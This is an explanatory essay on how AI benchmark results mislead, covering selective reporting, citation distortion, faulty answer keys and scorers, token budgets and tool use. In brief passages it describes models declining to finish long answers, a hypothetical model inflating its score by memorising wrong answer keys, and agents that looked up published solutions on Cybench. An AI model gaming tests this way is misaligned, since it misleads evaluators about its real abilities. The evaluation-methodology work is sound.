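Even unbiased readers can end up with different beliefs if they see different results. AI developers choose most of the scores that the public hears about. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. Readers who want to compare two companies' models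 often have few benchmarks with scores for both.

Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every score is correct. Suppose two companies' models are equally good overall, and each leads on ten of twenty benchmarks. If each company publishes only the ten on which its own model leads, its table will show that model winning every row. Someone who reads only one announcement will wrongly think that company's model is better overall, and people who read different announcements will disagree about which is better.

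Some of this variety has innocent causes. A model that makes videos needs different tests from one that writes software, and developers replace old benchmarks once most models score near the top. Baack and colleagues recorded what companies highlighted, mostly in press releases and blog posts. They could not see which other tests the companies had run, so they could not tell how many bad scores went unpublished. They also left out the longer technical documents that accompany many models.

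The study gives clearer evidence that developers interpret benchmarks to suit the occasion. Companies described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, and some changed their own description between releases. A reader may therefore see the same score presented as evidence of "reasoning" in one announcement and of something else in another. Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks tested mathematics, sometimes among other subjects, although several had broader names. People who work in industry now make up 43.9% of the highlighted benchmarks' authors, and academics make up 39.0%.

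These choices reach the public through journalists. Baack and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Nielsen, which found that news coverage of AI tends to rely on industry sources and often accepts their claims uncritically. They also cite a less pessimistic study by Magalhães and Smit, which found that newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil treated a large impact from AI as inevitable but reported disagreement about what form it would take.

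Companies also fund research. Baack and colleagues cite Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), who compare large technology companies' funding of academics to the tobacco industry's methods. The comparison is about who shapes the expertise that governments rely on, and it does not show that any particular result is wrong. Other funders have expectations too. Some philanthropies fund AI evaluations because they think very capable AI may arrive soon, and they might find slow progress less interesting than fast progress.

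A commentator who has argued for years that language models cannot reason, or that they will soon do most office work, has more to lose by conceding a point than an anonymous reader does. Their audience may also have come for that opinion. But these incentives are weak evidence about whether a claim is true. Gary Marcus, for example, had a long-held position to defend when he promoted Apple's study, yet its Tower of Hanoi result largely held up.

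### How citations create authority

A claim can become accepted because people keep citing it, even if the evidence has hardly grown. The neurologist Steven Greenberg showed how this works in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009). He traced the belief that in a muscle disease called inclusion body myositis, patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, which then damages the muscle. Beta amyloid is a protein best known for building up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease.

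Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the belief and mapped the 675 citations among them. Only ten of the papers contained the original experiments. Four of these supported the belief and six contained data that weakened or contradicted it, but the four supporting papers received 94% of the citations to this original evidence. Anyone who learned about the subject from later papers would hardly have known that there was evidence against the belief.

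Greenberg called this citation bias, and he found two further distortions. In amplification, reviews and other papers with no new data on a question repeat the claim and cite one another, so the number of apparent supporters grows while the evidence stays the same. In invention, a claim changes as people cite it. One paper suggests that something might be true, the next cites that paper as if it had shown this, and later papers cite the claim as fact.

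Amplification can grow very fast. Suppose ten papers cite one experiment, ten newer papers each cite all of those ten, and the pattern continues until there are five generations of papers. These 50 papers contain only 410 citations, but a reader can follow them from the newest papers back to the same experiment by 100,000 different routes. In Greenberg's real network, 675 citations produced 220,553 supporting paths.

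He found the same distortions in research grant applications, which he obtained from the US government under freedom of information law. Scientists had used the belief to argue for funding. A funder who accepts such an argument pays for more papers that start from the same belief, and those papers add to the citations.

Greenberg studied a single medical belief, so his percentages don't apply to AI, but the distortions he described are easy to recognise in writing about AI. Citing only METR's first trial is citation bias, and so is citing only the most favourable figure from its second. Dozens of articles about Apple's puzzle study added no data, but together they gave the impression of a large body of evidence. Some retellings presented the study's cautious suggestion of a barrier as proof that models cannot reason.

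Disputes about AI also spread faster than the one Greenberg traced. His network grew over more than a decade, while Alex Lawsen's joke about the puzzle study reached the technology press within days. Researchers repeated the joke's token calculation even after Lawsen had withdrawn it. People who cite a claim second-hand have little reason to check the original, so they may miss a correction.

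## How can an evaluator check that the tasks are valid?

Ana and Ben, the readers who drew different conclusions from a failed planning test, disagreed only about how likely the test was to be faulty. An evaluator can resolve much of that disagreement before anyone sees a score. Checking the tasks is tedious, and recent audits of well-known benchmarks suggest that many evaluators skip it.

### Proving that a task has a solution

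Before the study began, Apple's team could have used a short program to find that the River Crossing puzzles they later dropped had no solution. The smallest of these puzzles had six pairs and a three-seat boat.

In the six-pair puzzle, each of the twelve people is on one bank or the other, and so is the boat. That makes 13 two-way choices, and so at most 2¹³ = 8,192 positions. A breadth-first search works outward from the opening position:

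1. Start a list with the opening position, in which everyone and the boat are on the near bank.
2. Take the earliest unexamined position on the list and try every boatload of one, two or three people from the boat's side.
3. Reject a boatload if it puts an actor with someone else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, while their own agent is elsewhere.
4. Add each resulting position to the end of the list, unless it is already there.
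5. Stop if everyone has crossed, because the puzzle then has a solution. Otherwise go back to step 2. If no unexamined positions remain, there is no solution.

The opening position has 298 possible boatloads, of which 47 are legal: any one, two or three actors, or one actor with their own agent. The search continues from there until it has covered all 188 reachable positions, and none of them has everyone on the far bank. An ordinary laptop can finish the search in under a second.

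Six pairs cannot all cross in a three-seat boat because there are too many agents to move together. When there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds complete pairs. The boat can then take either one pair or all the agents on its side. But whenever the boat is back on the near bank, at most two pairs are across, so at least four agents remain and they cannot all fit. With five pairs, having two pairs across leaves only three agents, who do fit.

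The search covers only the number of pairs it was given. *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) gives the proof for every number of pairs from six up.

When a puzzle has a solution, a breadth-first search finds the shortest one, because it examines every position within ten crossings before any that needs eleven. But most tasks have far too many positions to search. For those tasks, the evaluator needs at least one worked solution that passes the scorer. For a software repair, the evaluator can run the original programmer's fix through the same tests that will score the model's fix.

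### Auditing the answer key

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced 2,500 expert-level questions because leading models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Writers had to submit questions that the models of the time got wrong. This rule kept the exam hard but also favoured questions with wrong answers in the key.

Suppose writers draft 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. A good model answers 760 of the 950 sound questions correctly, so the organisers discard those 760. It also answers the 50 faulty questions correctly, but its answers don't match the key, so those questions stay. The finished exam has 240 questions, and 21% of them are faulty, compared with 5% of the drafts.

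FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its agents on it. In 2025 it found that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. Scale AI, one of the exam's two makers, then ran its own check and reported an error rate of 18%.

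Physicists found more faults when they audited six physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) judged 86 of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions to be faulty. One question asks for a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio can't be either, but the answer key gave −√2. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.

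| Benchmark | Audit | What auditors found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2024 | Errors in an estimated 6.5% of questions, and in 57% of the virology questions checked | A re-checked set of 5,700 questions, MMLU-Redux |
| SWE-bench | 2024 | Unclear instructions, unfair tests or other faults in 68% of 1,699 tasks | A screened set of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified |
| SWE-bench Verified | Early 2026 | Tests that reject correct repairs in at least 59% of 138 tasks that models often failed | OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it |
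| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | 2025 | Answers that conflict with published research in about 29% of questions | A smaller vetted set |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | February 2026 | 1,143 of 2,500 questions in need of revision, and 689 still uncertain | A revised version, HLE-Verified |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | September 2026 | Faults in 86 of 202 questions | Auditors excluded them |
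| CMT-Benchmark (theory of solids and liquids) | September 2026 | Faults in 30 of 50 questions | Auditors repaired 29 and excluded one |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | September 2026 | Faults in 21 of the 56 problems checked | Auditors repaired 19 and excluded two |
| TheoPhysEval (theoretical physics) | October 2026 | Errors in several of 50 reference solutions, and two unclear prompts | Experts corrected the solutions, and the scoring allowed for the ambiguity |

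The two audits from 2024 are now out of date. Gema and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked a test that no longer separates leading models. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 programmers screened SWE-bench, in which a model must fix real bugs and pass the project's own tests. The screening missed many problems, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

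The error rates for Humanity's Last Exam differ partly because auditors covered different subjects and counted different faults. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) certified only 668 questions as written and classed 689 as uncertain, though these are not necessarily wrong. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version. The exam's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy test.

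### Testing the scorer

Even with a correct key, a scorer can mark a correct answer wrong. One problem in the PHYBench benchmark is to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls, with a fourth ball of the same weight *P* resting on top. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6), and the key had √6*P*/18. The two expressions are equal, but the scorer compared how they were written and gave the model's answer a score of zero.

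GPT-5.6-Sol failed 56 of 100 PHYBench questions on all five attempts. Ansari and colleagues attributed 40 of these failures to the scorer, 13 to the question or answer key, and three to the model. With a better scorer and without the 13 faulty questions, the model's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2%, which moved it from last to first among three models. The other two scored 89.9% and 87.6%, so the corrected results are too close to rank the three.

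An evaluator can catch such faults by giving the scorer answers whose correctness is known. For each task, these should include the right answer in two or three notations and some wrong answers, such as the right number with the wrong sign, the answer to a related question, and an empty reply. The empty reply would have exposed the τ-bench fault that gave an agent credit for doing nothing. Wrong answers are especially important when a language model does the scoring, because it may give credit too easily.

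In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked for numbers so that they would not have to judge formulas. One expert had asked for the rate at which a hypothetical particle, the axion, turns into light inside a material. The team added values for the particle's mass, speed and other quantities, so that the answer became two numbers that a program could check. They also included some irrelevant values so that the list would not reveal which ones mattered.

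Numerical answers can still be ambiguous. One CritPt problem required an energy but didn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and the conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. An auditor added the missing formula, which made the problem clear without making the physics easier.

CritPt also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a scorer. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on all 70 problems. Ansari's team gave the model 56 of them with the wording unchanged, compared its answers with their own solutions, and scored it at 82.6%. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall. The team attributes most of the gap to differences in evaluation, but the official answers are secret, so they could not check which original verdicts were wrong.

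### Matching the instructions to the scoring

In Blocks World, Shojaee and colleagues asked for the shortest solution but accepted any legal one. With enough room on the table, a solver can always unstack all the blocks and then build the goal stacks, using at most two moves per block. Checking that no shorter solution exists can take far more work, as Opus and Lawsen pointed out. A model that followed the instruction could therefore spend much of its effort on a check that earned no credit.

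Nobody has measured how much this lowered the scores, so readers can't use it to dismiss the failures. But the evaluator could have avoided the problem by asking for any valid solution, or by scoring the length as well.

River Crossing had a related mismatch. The prompt asked how the travellers should cross, and the scorer accepted only a list of boatloads, so a model that answered "this is impossible" could not earn a point. An evaluator who includes impossible tasks on purpose should tell the model that some have no solution and give credit for identifying them. The evaluator must also include solvable tasks, because models sometimes wrongly call those impossible. Without web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so on two TheoPhysEval problems.

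### Looking for leaked answers

The simplest check for contamination is to give a model the start of a question and see whether it completes the question word for word. In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks.

Evaluators can also change the details of a task and compare scores on the two versions. Many of the TheoPhysEval problems began as calculations in published papers, and the experts altered these calculations so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. If a model does much better on the published versions than on equally hard altered ones, it is probably relying on memory.

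Errors in an answer key can also help show whether a model has seen it. If a model gives the key's wrong answer of −√2 to the question about a ratio that cannot be negative, it has probably seen the key. One match could be a coincidence or a common mistake, but a dozen matches to unusual errors would be hard to explain any other way.

Keeping the tasks unpublished makes it less likely that a model has trained on them, but does not guarantee it hasn't. Some TheoPhysEval experts had used AI tools while working on their problems, so Chandra's team could not rule out a leak. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access and 46 without it, which shows that it rarely needed to look anything up during the test, but not what was in its training data.

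### Having qualified people try the tasks

A person who attempts a task without seeing the answer often notices a missing condition or ambiguous wording. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, auditors had to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. A mistaken derivation can look convincing to someone who reads it before thinking through the problem.

An evaluator needs more than one expert to check each task. On the other four benchmarks, two reviewers independently assessed 196 answers that the scorers had rejected, and they disagreed about 56. In 34 of these cases, they disagreed only about whether the question or the scorer was at fault. In the other 22, or 11% of the 196, they disagreed about whether the model had made a mistake. The reviewers could see a preliminary review written by AI, which may have influenced them.

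Careful checking takes a lot of expert time. For one TheoPhysEval problem, an expert whose paper it came from needed about a day to adapt his own calculation. At that rate, having two experts solve all 50 problems would take 100 working days.

AI models can reduce the cost of checking by helping to identify the answers that most need it. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several more problems than it had. They went back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case the model's answer was right. The model's attempts cost less than $3 per problem on average. An evaluator could run several strong models first and send an expert every task where the models agree with one another but not with the answer key.

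### Reading the transcripts

A score doesn't show why an answer was wrong. In one physics problem that asked for the sum of three factors, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the factors (48, 16 and 128) on all four attempts, but each time it added their reciprocals instead. This is a real error, but it is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the physics. Two weaker models made an error that is better evidence of a gap in understanding. On a four-dimensional problem in TheoPhysEval, they used formulas from a paper that are valid only in five dimensions.

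Evaluators need to read correct answers too. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell gives an example from her group's visual puzzles. OpenAI's o3 model stated a rule that did not fit the examples it was given, but by chance the rule produced the correct picture for the test question. The scorer could not distinguish this from an answer that followed the intended rule.

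### How faulty tasks distort high scores

Let *f* be the share of tasks with a wrong key, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound tasks, and *m* how often its answer matches a wrong key. Its score is then

score = (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *m*

If 10% of the tasks have a wrong key, a perfect model that never matches one scores 90%. Two strong models might compare like this:

| | Accuracy on sound tasks | Matches to wrong keys | Score |
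|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 0% | 89.1% |
| Model B | 95% | 0% | 85.5% |
| Model B, having memorised half of the wrong keys | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |

B makes five times as many errors as A on the sound tasks, but in the published scores it seems to fail only about a third more often. If B has memorised half of the wrong answer keys, its published score is higher than A's, even though it has not improved on the sound tasks.

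With 86 of 202 questions faulty, a perfect model would score only about 57% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, apart from chance matches with the answer key. GPT-5.6-Sol's original score of 47% was not far below that ceiling, although it looked middling.

A very high score is some evidence that the answer key is sound. After Epoch AI revised the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it. Unless the model had learned the answer key, the key can contain very few wrong answers.

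### Auditing successes as hard as failures

Critics often audit only the results they dislike, which can bias a score even if every fault they find is real. Suppose a model scores 60 out of 100. An enthusiast checks the 40 failures, finds ten correct answers that the scorer rejected, and raises the score to 70. A sceptic checks the 60 successes, finds ten wrong answers that the scorer accepted, and lowers the score to 50. An auditor who checked all 100 answers would find both sets of errors and leave the score at 60, because they cancel out.

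Much of the physics audit was one-sided in this way. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari's team checked only the 250 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 502 answers that the scorers had marked wrong. They attributed 143 of these results to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to the scorers and 12 to the model. Nobody checked the 252 answers that the scorers had marked correct.

Removing questions that a model has failed raises its score, whether or not the questions are faulty. If GPT-5.6-Sol failed the same 86 questions on every run of the physics exam, dropping them would alone raise its score from 47% to 82%, which is close to its corrected score of 78.7%. The reliability of the increase therefore depends on how accurately the experts judged those questions to be faulty.

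CMT-Benchmark gives stronger support for the same conclusion, because the auditors checked every question regardless of the model's answers and repaired nearly all the faulty ones instead of removing them. With the same scorer, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after the repairs. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 CritPt problems, and its Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4% on the corrected version. Anthropic benefits from a high score, but Ansari's team got a similar result with a different model.

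TheoPhysEval also rechecked apparent failures. Rechecking them is less worrying in this case because the answers are numbers that are very hard to guess. If a model and an expert independently reach the same number, they are unlikely to both be wrong, unless they relied on the same faulty paper.

The best time to audit the tasks is before any model has been tested, when nobody knows which models a correction will help. If the results are already in, the auditors should receive accepted and rejected answers mixed together, without the scorer's verdict or the model's name. They don't have to read every accepted answer. If they check 60 chosen at random and find none that the scorer should have rejected, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the accepted answers are wrong.

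Some faults will still be found late, as the two unclear TheoPhysEval prompts were after the final runs. When that happens, the evaluator should apply the same correction to every model and rescore all the answers, including those that had passed.

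## How much output, time and tooling should the model be given?

A sound task can still produce a misleading failure if the model has too little room to finish it. Critics of Apple's puzzle study blamed its 64,000-token limit for the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. A short calculation, which Apple's team could have done before running any tests, shows how much of the collapse the limit can explain.

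### Room for the answer

In the corrected version of their comment, Opus and Lawsen allow about 10 tokens for each of the 2ᴺ − 1 moves in a tower of *N* disks, so

tokens for the full list ≈ 10 × (2ᴺ − 1)

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Fits in 64,000? | Chance of a flawless list at 99.99% accuracy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes | 2% |
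| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No | Under 0.1% |

A model could not have written out all the moves for 13 or more disks within the output limit, however well it understood the puzzle. But the list for eight disks takes up only 4% of that limit, so the limit alone cannot explain why models failed there. As Apple replied, their first mistakes also usually came early in the list.

Twelve disks is a borderline case. The prompt required the complete list of moves whenever a model considered a solution in its working, and again in the final answer. Two copies take about 81,900 tokens, so a model that followed the instructions would have exceeded the output limit. Opus and Lawsen say that models usually skipped the first copy with large towers, so the limit may have affected few runs. Even so, an output limit should leave room for everything the prompt requires.

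An evaluator should add up the longest correct answer, any copies the prompt requires and a generous allowance for working, then set the output limit well above the total. If the model cannot produce that much text, the evaluator should leave out the largest puzzles. Time limits need the same care, because a slow server can use up the time without the model doing any more work.

### How small errors add up

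The last column of the table uses the error formula from the dispute over Apple's study, with *T* tokens in place of moves and an accuracy of *p* for each:

P(flawless) = *p*ᵀ

At 99.9% accuracy, the chance of a flawless eight-disk list falls from 77% to 8%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to one half:

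steps = ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. With the same chance of success, a model with 99.9% accuracy can complete 693 steps, and one with 99.99% can complete 6,931. The last two models look almost identical on a test of single steps, even though one can go ten times as far as the other on long tasks. People who read short benchmarks may therefore see progress stalling while those who read long ones see it speeding up.

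The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong, that mistakes are independent and that one mistake ruins the answer. None of these is quite true. Brackets and commas are easier to get right than the number of the next disk, and a model can sometimes catch a mistake in its working before it answers.

Sinha's group tested the assumption that a model's errors at each step are independent of its earlier ones. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total, a task that needs no planning. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but among those that answered without any working, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, though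 this did not happen with the reasoning models tested this way. When models had to add up many numbers in a single answer, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the simple formula fits real results badly. They suggest that a model pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors build up over a long text until one of them tips the model into a wrong token. In one simple case, their formula becomes

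accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task and *r* measures the noise. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 63% on tasks of 100 steps. The formula then gives 98% at 50 steps and 22% at 200, while independent errors would give 80% and 40%. Accuracy stays high for longer and then falls more steeply, so the collapse looks even more sudden.

The researchers also tried the Tower of Hanoi, with ten disks labelled in random order so that a memorised list would not help, and gave the models a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves, roughly as their formula predicted. But the formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and prompt, which makes a good fit easier to get. It also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the researchers made the model follow a fixed method. The results show that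 accumulated errors could cause a collapse like the one Apple reported, but they are weaker evidence that accumulated errors did cause it.

Both papers attribute the failures on long puzzles to execution rather than reasoning. Apple's team could reply that following a procedure exactly is part of what they meant by reasoning. Accumulated errors also can't explain everything in Apple's study. A model that knew the 11-move River Crossing solution for three pairs, and wrote 10 tokens per move with 99.9% accuracy per token, would write it without error about 90% of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed.

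### Recording why a run failed

On a puzzle that requires a long list of moves, a model scores zero whether it reaches the token limit, stops because the list is too long, or makes an illegal move. An evaluator should record these outcomes separately, as "cut off", "declined to continue" and "wrong", because only the third is direct evidence of a mistake. A larger token budget may help with the first, and a clearer instruction may help with the second.

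Software can detect when an answer was cut off, but it is harder to tell when a model has declined to answer. Some models stopped partway through the Hanoi list "to avoid making this too long". In Lawrence Chan's transcripts, a model said the list was too long and then gave a wrong one anyway. That answer should be counted as both "declined" and "wrong", but only someone who reads the transcript will know. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers in the requested format. A filter like this can remove refusals from the results, so an evaluator who uses one should publish how many answers it removed.

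Agents can fail in more ways. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. An evaluator learns little from this about whether the agent could have done the task if it had got past the CAPTCHA.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is a study published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far larger token budgets than usual. When they told the models whether each answer was right, about 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, ended because the tokens ran out. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, only about 1% ended for that reason. Nearly all the others ended because the model kept giving the same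 answer. More tokens are therefore much more likely to help on TerminalBench than on SWE-Bench Pro.

Long runs are hard to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to label the stages of a run and links each label to the transcript. The paper applies it to an agent that had spent 13 million tokens writing a research paper. The agent had delegated 89% of the tokens to other agents, and the labels showed mostly operational work and writing, with little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses. A critic who blamed a weak paper on a small budget would have to explain why the agent would have used more tokens to develop better ideas. The labels can be wrong, so a person still has to check the important ones.

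### Publishing the whole curve

If evaluators publish a score at only one budget, someone can always say that a larger budget would have changed it. Evaluators can answer this by publishing scores at many budgets. One set of runs is enough if they give every run a large budget and record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded.

Suppose a model attempts a task five times. Four attempts succeed, after 200,000, 900,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The model's score is 40% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 60% with 5 million and 80% with 10 million. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, recommends this method because it compares the same runs at every budget. One weakness is that a model may work differently if it is told that its budget is small.

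McFadyen's group drew such curves for seven benchmarks. For five of them, they also compared the score at the largest budget in common use with the score at their own limit:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
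| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, reports that larger budgets raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This differs from the table because the summary starts from 1 million tokens, and the table from 7.3 million and 16 million. A reader can cite the 25% to support high expectations of AI, or the 0.3 points to support low ones. The full curve shows that most of the improvement comes before the largest budgets.

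A fixed token budget limits models most on long tasks. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that would take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

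The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI measures cybersecurity tasks by how long a person would need, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. The 14-hour figure is less certain because it exceeds the longest task in the set, which AISI says takes 12 hours.

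More tokens do not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports a joint testing exercise in which one model gained almost nothing from a much larger token budget on Cybench, a set of security challenges. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score on a defensive security test with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. A critic who blames a low score on the token budget should be able to show that the score was still rising as the budget increased.

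### More attempts and other scaffolds

An evaluator also has to decide how many answers a model may give. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 per run and counted the run as a success if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, answers after the first added 9 points without feedback and 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right.

Extra attempts make an able model less likely to fail by accident, but they also give a weak model more chances to guess. If a guess is right 5% of the time, 20 independent guesses will include at least one right answer 64% of the time. Feedback between attempts is reasonable in programming, where a person can also run the tests and try again. It is harder to justify on an exam question, because a user who knew which answers were wrong would have less need to ask.

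How tokens are divided among runs also matters. On HealthBench, a much longer run hardly helped. But when McFadyen's group divided the same total number of tokens among ten separate runs and counted only the best one, the average success rate rose from 50% to 78%. A patient would get better advice only if somebody knew which of the ten answers to trust.

Scaffolds can change a result even more. Su and colleagues found that models did worse on the Tower of Hanoi when they made one move at a time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) also divided the puzzle into single moves, but had several copies of a model vote on each one. This system solved a 20-disk tower, which takes more than a million moves. Someone who had seen only one of these studies would badly misjudge what working step by step can do. Evaluators should repeat at least part of a test with a second scaffold,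 as the CRUX project did in its study of AI research.

### Is writing a program a way of solving the puzzle?

Critics of Apple's study complained that the models could not run code. In their revised study, Shojaee and colleagues compare this complaint to a student in a calculus exam protesting that software could do the integration instantly. The teacher already has the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands. They add that the models have probably seen ready-made programs for these puzzles in training, so using one would reveal nothing about their reasoning.

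They are right about ready-made programs, but the exam is a poor analogy for the largest towers. A teacher who wants to test whether a student understands integration does not set a problem with a thousand steps and give no marks if one step is wrong, because that would mostly test how carefully the student can work.

Apple's team also doubt that a model could write complex code or coordinate tools if it cannot carry out steps reliably. But in Lawsen's few trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct program for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle far larger than any it could solve by listing the moves.

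Execution without code sometimes matters, and enthusiasts go too far if they conclude otherwise. Sinha's group point out that reasoning is often too fuzzy to turn into a program. For example, a model that reads 500 contracts to find unusual clauses has to make most of the judgements itself, and an error rate that is harmless in one contract may cause problems across all 500.

Whether a program counts depends on the claim:

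| Claim under test | Tools | Suitable task |
|---|---|---|
| The model can carry out a long procedure exactly | None | Write out every move, with the method supplied |
| The model understands a familiar method | None | Give single moves from the middle of the solution |
| The model can work out a new method | Code allowed | Solve a puzzle with unfamiliar rules |
| A product built on the model can solve the puzzle | Whatever its users have | Solve the puzzle as a user would ask it |

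Asking for single moves rules out output length as the reason a model fails. In the shortest solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, for example, move 500 moves the third-smallest disk. A model can work this out from the binary form of 500, which ends in two zeros, without listing the first 499 moves. The smallest disk makes every second move, so a model that always named it would be right about half the time. The evaluator should therefore ask about many different moves and require the pegs as well as the disk. If a model gets these right but fails to write the full list, it probably understands the method and has trouble carrying it out.

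Puzzles with unfamiliar rules might satisfy both sides, since Apple's team accepts that tools are valuable when there is no ready-made program and the model has to reason its way to one. An evaluator could forbid certain disks from resting on certain pegs, then run a search to confirm that the puzzle is still solvable. The model could write and run unlimited code, but it would have to work out what the code should do.

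Some tools can defeat the purpose of a test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an evaluation on Cybench in which agents with web access found published solutions containing the exact answers. Evaluators should choose tools that fit the claim they are testing. An evaluator testing whether an agent can break into a system, for example, should not let it look up a published solution.

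### When does failure show inability?

No budget can prove that a model could never succeed, but at some point inability becomes the best explanation for its failures. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks as the budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues treat the curve of success rate against tokens as nearly flat if, judged from the last doubling, it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. This works out to a gain of less than about 0.3 points in that doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, 0.3 points is only one or two successes, so chance can easily decide whether a curve counts as flat.

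A flat curve also needs interpreting. On The Last Ones, the curves for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, a much stronger Anthropic model, both levelled off before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had got stuck early in the attack, while Mythos Preview had completed most of it. Since Mythos Preview got so far under the same conditions, a broken test probably doesn't explain Sonnet 4.5's failure.

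The number of attempts also limits what we can conclude. Apple's team took 25 answers at each puzzle size. If all 25 are wrong, the model could still have a success rate of up to about 11%, at a 95% confidence level. That rate is practically useless to someone who needs a reliable assistant, but alarming to someone worried about a hacker who can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once.

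Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure to get three pairs across the river is a good test of these standards. Neither the token limit nor accumulated errors can explain the failure, so it is good evidence that the model could not reliably solve the puzzle as Apple worded it. It is weaker evidence that the model could not solve the puzzle at all, because Chan found that models did much better when he used one of the puzzle's traditional names. It shows very little about language models in general, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same puzzle.

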